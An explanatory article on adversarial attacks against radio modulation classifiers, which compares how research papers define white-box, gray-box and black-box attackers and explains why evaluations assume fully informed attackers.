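# The white-box threat model and the evaluation of radio signal classifiers

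## What does a radio signal classifier do, and how can it be attacked?

A radio signal classifier takes a short recording of a radio signal and identifies what kind of signal it is, usually by its modulation. An attacker can make it give the wrong answer by adding small, deliberately computed changes to the signal. Since about 2018, engineers have been measuring how small those changes can be and how much an attacker must know to find them. Some tests use the white-box threat model, which assumes that the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its trained weights and any defence. Researchers make this assumption to measure how badly a model can fail.

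### Modulation and I/Q samples

A radio transmitter sends information by varying a steady wave, called the carrier. This process is called modulation. AM broadcasts vary the carrier's strength to follow a continuous signal such as a voice, and FM broadcasts vary its frequency in the same way. Digital schemes switch the carrier between a fixed set of states, or symbols. BPSK uses two phases (positions within the wave's cycle), so each symbol carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases, so each symbol carries two bits. QAM16 combines changes of strength and phase into sixteen states, which gives four bits per symbol, but the states are closer together, so less noise is needed to confuse them. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists frequency switching in Bluetooth, phase switching in Wi-Fi and satellite links, and QAM in 4G and 5G as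 typical uses.

A receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier's frequency and stores the result at each instant as an I/Q sample, a pair of numbers giving the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q. When the pair is plotted as a point on a plane, its distance from the origin is the wave's strength and its angle is the phase. A perfect QPSK signal would settle on four points, at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. In real signals, the points rotate because the transmitter's and receiver's clocks drift apart, echoes from buildings blur one symbol into the next, and the receiver adds noise.

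For decades, engineers classified signals using statistics designed to differ from one modulation to another. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, fed the raw I/Q samples to a neural network instead, and it recognised weak signals better than classifiers built on hand-designed statistics. Each recording was only 128 samples long, or about 128 microseconds at a million samples per second, and contained between 8 and 16 symbols.

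### The classifier as a function

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) write the classifier as a function f(x; θ), where x is the list of 256 numbers from 128 I/Q pairs and θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The function outputs a score for each modulation, and the predicted modulation is the one with the highest score.

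Inside, the network is a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input h₀ by a table of weights W, adds a constant b and replaces negative results by zero:

h₁ = max(0, h₀W + b)

A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position along the recording, so it responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The last layer converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which engineers read as probabilities.

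Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single signal comes down to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.11; a probability of 0.1 yields 2.3. Training then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list showing how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

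θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇θ L

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. To attack the classifier, an attacker uses the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input. The result, ∇x L, is a list of 256 numbers that describe which small change to the received signal would raise the loss fastest. Someone who has the weights can compute it exactly.

### Who uses such classifiers

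In dynamic spectrum access, a radio uses frequencies that their licensed users have left idle, and it has to work out which transmitters are nearby before it sends anything. Regulators also want to know who is using a band and whether they are allowed to. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, has a recommendation in force on this, *Technical identification of digital signals* (2017). *Radio Spectrum Analytics* (O'Shea, 2016) describes the task as difficult largely because monitoring equipment collects large numbers of unlabelled signals, and enforcement staff and policy makers need short, clear summaries of them.

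Huang and colleagues also name signals intelligence and electronic warfare, where the sender may want the classifier to fail. Device identification is a related task with different labels. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called *Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems* that aimed to recognise individual transmitters by the "fingerprint" that hardware imperfections leave on their signals, partly because thieves can clone a device's software identity. An error in device identification could let an impostor onto a network, whereas an error in spectrum sharing might lead a radio to transmit over a licensed user.

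### The standard test bed

Much of the research on attacks uses one public dataset, RML2016.10a. It holds 220,000 signals in 11 modulations. Eight are digital (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, CPFSK, GFSK and PAM4) and three are analog (WBFM, AM-SSB and AM-DSB). Sadeghi and Larsson chose it because both the data and the code of a matching classifier were freely available.

The signals come at 20 levels of signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), from −20 to 18 decibels (dB) in steps of 2, with an average of 1,000 signals per modulation at each level. SNR is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise, and its value in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, and at −20 dB the noise is a hundred times as strong as the signal.

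O'Shea and West (2016) made the data entirely in software, as they describe in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. They modulated the analog signals with the first episode of the podcast *Serial* and the digital ones with the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that every bit pattern was equally likely. A simulated channel added clock drift, fading and noise. They then cut out stretches of 128 samples and scaled each to the same energy. How much a test on such data can show about a classifier in service depends heavily on how closely the data resembles real received signals.

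The matching classifier is VT-CNN2, a small network with two convolutional layers of 256 and 80 filters, a layer of 256 units and an output layer of 11. O'Shea and West offered it as an example, saying it was optimised for an earlier version of the data and had "not yet been tuned at all" for RML2016.10a. The 87.4% accuracy that O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy reported for this design is therefore a result on the earlier data. *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Modulation Classification* (2017) described a network that improved on VT-CNN2's accuracy by about 13.5%. Huang and colleagues compared eight networks in 2026, and the best reached 91.59% accuracy on RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 12 dB.

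At 0 dB, all eight networks confused QAM16 and QAM64, whose symbol patterns partly coincide, and nearly all misclassified some WBFM signals as AM-DSB. The WBFM and AM-DSB signals both carry speech, and during a pause each is little more than a bare carrier. A classifier thus makes mistakes even without an attacker, and how many depends heavily on the SNR. Any figure for the damage done by an attack should therefore be reported with the accuracy at the same SNR without the attack.

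A second dataset, RML2018.01A, is harder. It comes from *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) and covers 24 modulations, including dense ones such as QAM256, at SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Each signal has 1,024 samples, so the classifier's input grows to 2,048 numbers. DeepSig, which distributes the data, describes it as two million examples that mix simulated signals with over-the-air recordings. For the recordings, O'Shea and colleagues sent signals between two software-controlled radios across a laboratory, which distorts signals less than a typical outdoor channel. Larger collections now exist. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues argued that the older sets lacked variety and introduced one with 5 million synthetic signals in 53 classes. Huang and colleagues' comparison still used the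 2016 RadioML data as a benchmark.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal r that an attacker adds to the input x to make the classifier err. Sadeghi and Larsson define it, for a given input and classifier, as the smallest r for which x + r gets a different label from x. Random noise of the same power usually does far less harm because its direction in the 256-dimensional input space is random, whereas the attacker picks a direction in which the classifier's scores change quickly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) describe a QPSK signal that the classifier labels as QAM16 after the attacker adds the perturbation.

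"Small" needs a different meaning here than in image recognition, where the idea originated. An altered image usually has to remain recognisable to a person, but nobody looks at I/Q samples that way. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) instead uses the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. This suits an attacker who is also the transmitter and wants to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper while still getting the message through. For an attacker who transmits separately, power is the natural measure, so Adesina and colleagues recommend the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of r and whose square is the perturbation's energy.

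An attacker applies perturbations of this kind to a model that has already been trained. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion and distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding false examples to the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger during training and presents it to the trained model later. For radio, Adesina and colleagues mention a chosen phase shift as the trigger. White-box tests of signal classifiers mostly concern evasion, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained weights.

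### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

It makes no sense to call a classifier robust without specifying the attacker, because an attacker with unlimited power could drown out any signal and replace it with another. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

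An attack can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to x, and y is the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any mistake, so that C(x + r) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + r) = y*, where y* is a class the attacker has picked. One example is making the classifier label a QAM16 signal as QAM64. This is probably an easy target, because classifiers often confuse the two without an attack, so targeted results are hard to interpret unless the researchers report which targets they chose.

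Capabilities are the limits on what the attacker may do, chiefly the perturbation budget, which is the greatest perturbation power or size that the test allows. Researchers often also assume, without stating it, that the attacker can alter the model's input directly, as Carlini and colleagues point out. For radio, this means adding the perturbation r to the I/Q samples after the signal has passed through the channel and the receiver. In an over-the-air attack, the perturbation first travels through its own channel, which changes it.

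A white-box attacker knows the complete model, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows none of its internals.

Once all this is fixed, robustness can be estimated. A common definition, given by Carlini and colleagues, measures robustness by the average loss when each signal receives the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Radio papers more often report robust accuracy, the share of signals that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. If it labels 80 of 100 signals correctly without an attack and 30 with one, its robust accuracy under that attack is 30%. Researchers usually cannot find the most damaging perturbation exactly, so they use the best attack they have, and a poor attack makes the classifier appear more robust than it is.

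### Measuring the perturbation against signal and noise

Sadeghi and Larsson proposed two ratios for stating the budget. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise. Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR. In decibels, multiplication becomes addition:

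PNR[dB] = PSR[dB] + SNR[dB]

Suppose the SNR is 10 dB and the perturbation is as strong as the noise. Then the PNR is 0 dB and the PSR is 0 − 10 = −10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. Because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the perturbation's amplitude is about a third of the signal's (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

The same PNR stands for very different perturbations at different SNRs:

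| SNR | PSR when PNR is 0 dB | Perturbation power ÷ signal power | Perturbation amplitude ÷ signal amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 10 dB | 10 | 3.16 |
| 0 dB | 0 dB | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 18 dB | −18 dB | 0.016 | 0.13 |

Sadeghi and Larsson consider a perturbation nearly imperceptible to the receiver when its PNR is at or below 0 dB, because it is then no stronger than the noise. This limit is strict at high SNR, but at an SNR of −10 dB it allows a perturbation with ten times the power of the signal, which is hard to describe as imperceptible.

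Each example in RML2016.10a includes simulated noise, so a recording's energy is the combined energy of the signal and the noise. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise adds only a tenth to the signal's power and barely affects the PSR. At −20 dB, the noise has a hundred times the signal's power, so a PSR computed from the whole recording would be about 20 dB lower than one computed from the signal alone.

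## What does a white-box attacker know?

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, tested a neural network against an attacker with "complete knowledge about the model architecture, related hyperparameters, and the test data". They called this assumption "fairly standard". Many researchers make a similar assumption, but their list does not include the trained weights, and "test data" could mean at least three things.

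### Architecture and weights

A network's architecture consists of the number, type and size of its layers, and the function that each layer applies to its results. The network that Usama and colleagues attacked has four fully connected hidden layers and an output layer. Someone who knows only the architecture can write down the form of f(x; θ), but cannot calculate its value for a given signal without the numbers in θ.

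The gradient needs those numbers too. In the simplest case, a classifier with a single layer computes its scores as xW + b. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is then

∇x L = W(p − y)

where p is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes, and y is a list with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. The weights W appear in the formula directly, and p depends on them as well. In a deeper network, the weights of every layer enter the calculation.

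Two classifiers with the same architecture can give the same score for an input but respond differently when that input is perturbed. Suppose two toy classifiers each take two numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, compute the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and choose class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The first has the weights (2, −1) and the second has (1, 1). Both have a score of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% for class A. An attacker who has the first classifier's weights lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.6 each. The first classifier's score falls to −0.3, so its label changes to B, while the second classifier's score stays at 1.5. Real networks trained on the same data resemble each other more than these two do, which is why a perturbation computed on one sometimes works on another.

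Usama and colleagues almost certainly gave their attack the weights. Elsewhere in the paper they describe a white-box attacker as having "perfect knowledge about the victim model", and the attack they chose follows gradients. Their list probably omits the weights because of loose usage, which is common in this literature. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), an early and general paper on the subject, counts the weights as part of the architecture. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) likewise list the weights and the loss function in brackets after "DNN architecture".

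Even the current NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is inconsistent about what a white-box attacker knows. Its general definition of white-box attacks lists the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. A few pages later, the part on evasion lists the architecture and the parameters, meaning the weights. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) cites NIST and repeats the first list, which omits the weights.

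### Hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that an engineer chooses. Some describe the architecture, such as the number of layers. Others control training, such as the learning rate, which is the step size η.

The learning rate affects which weights training produces, but it is not part of the finished classifier f(x; θ). If two training runs with different learning rates ended at the same weights, they would produce the same classifier with the same gradients. An attacker who has the weights therefore gains nothing from knowing the learning rate, though it helps an attacker who lacks the weights and wants to train a surrogate model that resembles the target.

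A few settings still affect predictions after training, and a white-box attacker does need those. Usama and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a signal by a vote among the 15 most similar training signals. The number 15 is a hyperparameter, and changing it can change the label. This kind of classifier has no weights in the usual sense and uses its training data for every prediction, so the attacker needs that data as well. The dropout rate can also matter after training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, normally only during training, but *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that leaves it on afterwards, so the rate affects every prediction.

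### Three meanings of "test data"

Knowledge of the test data most naturally means access to the held-out dataset, the labelled signals that engineers set aside to measure accuracy. Sadeghi and Larsson used half of RML2016.10a for this. An attacker with such a dataset knows what kind of signals the classifier will receive. An attacker who also has the model can compute a universal perturbation in advance, without knowing the particular signals that will arrive.

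"Test data" can also mean the exact waveform that the classifier is about to process. This is a much stronger assumption in radio. With s for the transmitted signal and δ for the transmitted perturbation, Kim and colleagues model what the receiver gets as

r = Hₜs + Hₐδ + n

Hₜ is the channel from the transmitter to the receiver, Hₐ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver, and n is the noise. Each channel multiplies every sample by a number that changes its strength and phase. Without an attack, the classifier receives Hₜs + n, where s is the transmitted symbols. To know this input in advance, the attacker would have to know the symbols, the channel and the noise. Nobody can know the noise in advance, because it is random and much of it comes from the receiver's electronics during reception.

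A test on stored data avoids this difficulty because each recording already includes the channel's effects and the noise. The test program reads the recording, computes a perturbation for exactly those numbers and adds it. At an SNR of −10 dB, about 91% of the recording's power is noise, so the perturbation is tailored mostly to noise.

Waiting for the signal does not solve the problem either. A recording lasts only about 128 microseconds, so an attacker who captured all of it before computing anything would be too late to change it. The attacker's recording would also differ from the target's, because it would come through a different channel and contain different noise. In *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), the attacker uses such a recording as a substitute for the unknown input.

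Sadeghi and Larsson acknowledged that their white-box attack requires knowledge of the exact input, which they called "not a practical assumption". *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) made the same judgement, citing the problem of synchronising with the signal. An attacker who is also the transmitter knows the transmitted symbols, but still cannot know the noise at the eavesdropper's receiver.

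General definitions of a white-box attacker seldom mention knowledge of the input. Much of the early research was on spam filtering and malware detection, where the attacker writes the email or program and so already has the input. In radio, the signal often comes from someone else, so the attacker may not have it.

In the third meaning, the attacker knows the true label. An untargeted attack usually raises the loss for the correct class, so its formula contains the label y, and Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box algorithm takes the label as a separate input. In a test, the dataset supplies the label with each recording. Outside a test, an attacker who is not the transmitter would have to work out the modulation, which is the same task the classifier performs.

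An attacker who has the model and the input but not the true label can use the classifier's predicted label instead. This gives the same gradient whenever the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, pushing the signal away from the predicted class may correct the mistake. A targeted attack can use the gradient for the chosen class y* alone, so it needs the true label only to make sure that y* is a wrong answer.

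### How the definitions differ

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describe the attacker's knowledge as a list of four items, (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the set of features that the model uses, f is the learning algorithm together with the objective it minimises, and w is the trained weights. A hat over a letter marks a substitute that the attacker has collected or trained:

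- Perfect knowledge is (D, X, f, w). Biggio and Roli equate it with a white-box attack.
- Limited knowledge is gray-box. In one version, (D̂, X, f, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the type of model, collects similar data and trains new weights. In another, (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), the attacker also has to guess the type of model.
- Zero knowledge, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), is black-box.

Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker's knowledge in this last case is never zero. Anyone who knows what a classifier is for can guess what kind of data it was trained on. Someone attacking a modulation classifier, for example, could reasonably guess that the training data were I/Q samples of common modulations.

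Other researchers draw the lines elsewhere:

| Source | What the white-box attacker knows | Attackers who know less |
|---|---|---|
| Usama and colleagues | Architecture, related hyperparameters and test data | Black-box: can only query the model |
| *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* | The trained weights | Black-box: has the full training dataset, but neither the architecture nor the weights |
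| Kim and colleagues | Weights, loss function, the receiver's input, and the channel from attacker to receiver | Black-box: has limited information about the input and the model |
| Adesina and colleagues | Training data, architecture, algorithm, trained model and input; over the air, also the channel | Gray-box: has part of this, for example only statistics of the channel. Black-box: has neither the training data nor the model |
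| Carlini and colleagues | The complete model with its weights, and any defence | Black-box: does not know the model, but may have queries or the training data |
| Biggio and Roli | Training data, features, algorithm and weights | Gray-box: has substitutes for some items. Black-box: has substitutes for all |
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Training data, architecture and hyperparameters; for evasion, architecture and weights | Gray-box: has the architecture without the weights, or the weights without the training data. Black-box: has little or no knowledge, perhaps queries |
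| Ge and colleagues | Architecture, defence and all weights | Translucent-box: knows the training process, but not the weights. Black-box: can only query the model |

Carlini and colleagues classify an attacker who has the weights but has never seen the training data as white-box, while NIST classifies the same attacker as gray-box. Carlini and colleagues' definition is more useful for evasion. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker may know less about the training data than someone without the weights, but still consider the white-box attacker strictly more powerful at generating adversarial examples because they can compute on the target itself.

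Papers also disagree about whether an attacker with partial knowledge of the channel counts as white-box. Kim and colleagues describe an attack with limited channel information and still call it white-box, since the attacker has the model. Adesina and colleagues use partial channel knowledge as their example of a gray-box attack. The attacker might know, for example, whether the signal arrives only by scattered echoes or also by a strong direct path, but not the channel's exact effect on each sample. Yalin Sagduyu is an author of both papers. The attacker in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) knows the classifier, the training dataset and the channel's statistics, so it would be white-box in Kim and colleagues' terms and gray-box in Adesina and colleagues'.

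One remedy is to describe the attacker's knowledge by category instead of with a single term such as "white-box". Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) argue in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, that poorly defined knowledge has made attacks hard to compare. They split this knowledge into four categories: model, data, training and defence. Within the model category, they separate the weights from the architecture, and access to the classifier's scores from access to its final labels.

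They also rank information by a rule: roughly, one piece is at least as strong as another if an efficient calculation can derive the second from the first. Scores are stronger than labels because the highest score gives the label, but the label doesn't reveal the scores. Similarly, an attacker with the architecture and weights can compute the scores for any signal without querying the target. The scheme comes from image classification, so researchers applying it to radio have to add the channel and the timing.

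### Knowledge of the defence

A white-box attacker also knows about any defence the classifier has. Radio researchers have adopted this rule in some recent work. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), the white-box attacker knows the defender's architectures, parameters and data. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also defines the attacker's knowledge relative to the whole defended system.

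Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret, on two conditions. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A defence that draws new random numbers for every input can meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A defence that adds the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

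The term "zero-knowledge" is ambiguous. Biggio and Roli use it for a black-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, and they see no justification for studying such an attacker. A "zero-knowledge" result could therefore come from an attacker who knows every weight of the undefended model.

### What "black-box" leaves open

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* uses "black-box" for an attacker who has the complete training dataset but knows neither the architecture nor the weights. That attacker can train a different network on the examples used to train the target. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which deals with recognizing individual devices, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the dataset but doesn't know the model's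 structure. Its black-box attacker has neither and must find substitutes for both. The two papers could therefore classify the same experiment differently.

Usama and colleagues do not keep to their own definition of a black-box attacker. In their introduction, a black-box attacker queries the deployed model and uses the responses to compute a perturbation. In their experiment, they computed perturbations on the neural network and applied them to the other classifiers "under black-box assumptions". They do not describe any queries.

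Ge and colleagues found that some authors use the term "black-box" for attacks through surrogate models, and others for attacks that ignore the defence. Ge and colleagues reserve it for attacks that rely on queries, partly because the methods have little in common: a surrogate attacker trains models locally, while a query attacker sends the target many inputs and observes its outputs.

For radio, query access is itself a substantial assumption. An online image classifier may return a label to anyone who uploads a picture, but Adesina and colleagues note that an attacker over the air cannot directly query a transmitter's classifier and read its result. The attacker has to infer the decision by watching how the other radio behaves.

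### The translucent-box attacker

Ge and colleagues introduced the term "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture, defence, training algorithm and training data distribution, but does not have the trained weights. This is a kind of gray-box attacker.

With this information, the attacker can repeat the training to obtain one or more surrogate models. These will not be exact copies of the target, because training usually starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and dropout adds more randomness. Ge and colleagues say that the surrogates may be similar to the target or quite different from it, depending on how much randomness the training involves. A perturbation computed on the surrogates may or may not work on the target.

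*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* describes a "slightly more realistic case" than white-box, in which the attacker has the actual training dataset. Ge and colleagues describe nearly the same attacker, but theirs knows only the distribution of the training data. Biggio and Roli's closest equivalent has to collect data from a similar source.

Ge and colleagues consider the white-box assumption realistic for academic work, because published papers generally describe the architecture, training, defence and dataset. It certainly holds for VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a, which anyone can download. It is less obviously realistic for a classifier that a regulator or an army has trained on its own recordings.

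An attacker who has the architecture, the training settings and a set of labelled signals, but not the weights, could train a surrogate, and the attack would work only if the perturbations transferred to the target classifier. Usama and colleagues' list, read literally, is closer to describing this attacker than a white-box one.

### What a paper should state

Seven items are enough to remove most of these ambiguities. Timing is the easiest for authors to overlook, because adding a perturbation to a signal in a computer lines the two up automatically. Over the air, the attacker has to match both the start of the signal and its phase. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) assumes that the perturbation arrives with a random phase shift, since matching the phase would probably require close coordination with the radios under attack.

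*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) states clearly and briefly what its attacker knows. It studies radios in which neural networks replace the conventional transmitter and receiver. It assumes the attacker knows the receiving network's architecture and weights, says that perfect synchronisation and channel knowledge may not hold in practice, and calls this setting a "controlled full-knowledge benchmark".

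The last column of this checklist applies the seven items to the paper by Usama and colleagues:

| Item | What the paper should state | What Usama and colleagues state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whether the attacker has the trained weights or only the architecture | Not in the list, but "perfect knowledge" of the model implies them |
| Defence | Which defences the attacker knows, and which random values stay secret | They test models without a defence |
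| Training data | Whether the attacker has the actual training set, similar data or none | Nothing |
| Input | Whether the attacker has the exact samples at the classifier, a separately received copy, or only examples of the same kind | "Test data"; the attack computes a perturbation for each test example, so it uses the exact samples |
| Label | Whether the attack uses the true label, the predicted label or neither | Nothing, unless "test data" includes the labels |
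| Channel | Whether the perturbation passes through a channel, and whether the attacker knows that channel exactly, statistically or not at all | Nothing; they add the perturbation directly to the stored samples |
| Timing | Whether the perturbation lines up with the signal in time and phase | Nothing; adding it to stored samples makes the alignment perfect |

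## Why do researchers assume an attacker who knows so much?

The oldest reason for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from military cryptography. In January 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements in *La cryptographie militaire* for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

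Kerckhoffs objected to relying on secret tables, codebooks and machines, but he accepted that the key could stay secret. Many officers would have to carry the equipment, so any battle one of them fought in could expose it, even if nobody betrayed it. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

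In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) made "open design" one of eight principles for secure computers. They argued that reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check it for themselves, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the same principle to machine learning and consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even in a black-box threat model.

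Saltzer and Schroeder added in a footnote that not everyone agreed, especially people used to military security. The dissenters accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but would still have kept its design secret to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. This objection matters here because signal classifiers often have military uses. It supports keeping a classifier secret in service, but an army can do that and still test the classifier against an attacker who has it. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, notes that even the US National Security Agency, which resisted open cipher designs for decades, now encrypts classified information with AES, a publicly developed standard.

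### Are the weights a legitimate secret?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender a secret key, and a defender could claim that the weights are the key, so the principle does not settle whether the attacker should have them. Ge and colleagues consider it consistent with the principle to test against their translucent-box attacker, who knows everything about the training process but lacks the weights. The argument for giving the attacker the weights as well is that they make a poor key by Carlini and colleagues' two conditions, which are that a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries.

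Engineers can replace leaked weights by retraining, but they then have to deliver the new model to every receiver. Kerckhoffs similarly warned that armies should not count on being able to change keys during a long campaign. Retraining also achieves less than changing a key, because a new key makes the old one useless for reading new messages. A classifier retrained on the same signals may closely resemble the old one, so the attacker can still use the leaked model as a surrogate for the new one.

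An attacker can also learn about the weights by querying the classifier. Suppose a toy classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and chooses class A if the score is positive. An attacker who knows only the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ tries different inputs and finds that the label changes at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1. The score must be zero there, so 0.5w₁ + w₂ = 0 and w₁ = −2w₂. One more query shows which side of the boundary belongs to class A. The attacker then knows which direction lowers the score fastest, which is enough for an attack even though the size of the weights is still unknown.

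A real network has far more weights and would take far more queries. An attacker over the air may not be able to query the network at all, so a receiver that never reveals its decisions might meet the second condition in practice. That receiver would still fail the first condition, and an attacker who captured it would not need queries.

Random numbers drawn afresh for each signal do meet both conditions. Suppose a defender tosses a coin for every signal to choose between the classifier above and a second one that computes x₁ + x₂. Replacing the secret takes no effort, and learning one toss does not help to predict the next. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.5, the earlier attack, which lowers x₁ by 0.6 and raises x₂ by 0.6, fools only the first classifier, so it works about half the time. If the attacker instead lowers x₁ by 1.1 and x₂ by 0.6, the scores become −0.1 and −0.2, and the attack works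 whichever classifier is used. The perturbation's Euclidean norm rises from 0.85 to 1.25, so the coin toss makes a reliable attack require a larger perturbation but does not prevent it.

White-box attackers do much the same with real randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of robustness research and lists this averaging among a handful of techniques that were enough to break most early defences.

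### Worst cases, falsifiable claims and comparisons

The other reasons have little to do with secrecy. One is that ordinary testing rarely finds rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion trials. After a million random trials, the chance of having seen even one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that the model gets wrong, using the gradient to guide the search. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model misclassified fewer than one in a hundred million ordinary examples.

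Schwinn and colleagues say that the white-box threat model became the most common one because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. If a strong attack fails, accidental disturbances within the same budget probably won't cause an error either, which is useful to an engineer who isn't worried about attackers. But an echo or a burst of interference can easily change a radio signal by more than the budget, and the test doesn't cover those cases.

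White-box claims are also easier to refute, because anyone with the published model can try a new attack on it. If the defender withholds the model, a failed attack proves little, since the attacker may have lacked information. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and circumvented seven. Across that paper and two others, Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that turned out weaker than first reported.

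Comparisons between papers become simpler too. A black-box result depends on how many queries the attacker makes, or on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. A white-box attacker works on the target itself, so these choices disappear. For example, *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* compares a large and a compact modulation classifier, both trained on perturbed signals, under the same white-box attack:

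| PNR | Accuracy of the large model | Accuracy of the compact model |
|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 86.3% | 78.8% |
| −20 dB | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| −10 dB | 63.1% | 50.8% |

The gap widens from 7.5 to 12.3 percentage points as the perturbation gets stronger. Since the attacker had the weights of both models, the compact model did not do worse merely because it was easier to imitate. But the comparison is fair only if the attack works about equally well on both, and some defences block a standard attack without removing the weakness it exploits.

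Standardising on white-box tests also leaves some defences out of comparisons. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* describes an earlier radio defence that combines several networks, but does not compare against it because it was designed for black-box attackers. That defence might still be useful against them.

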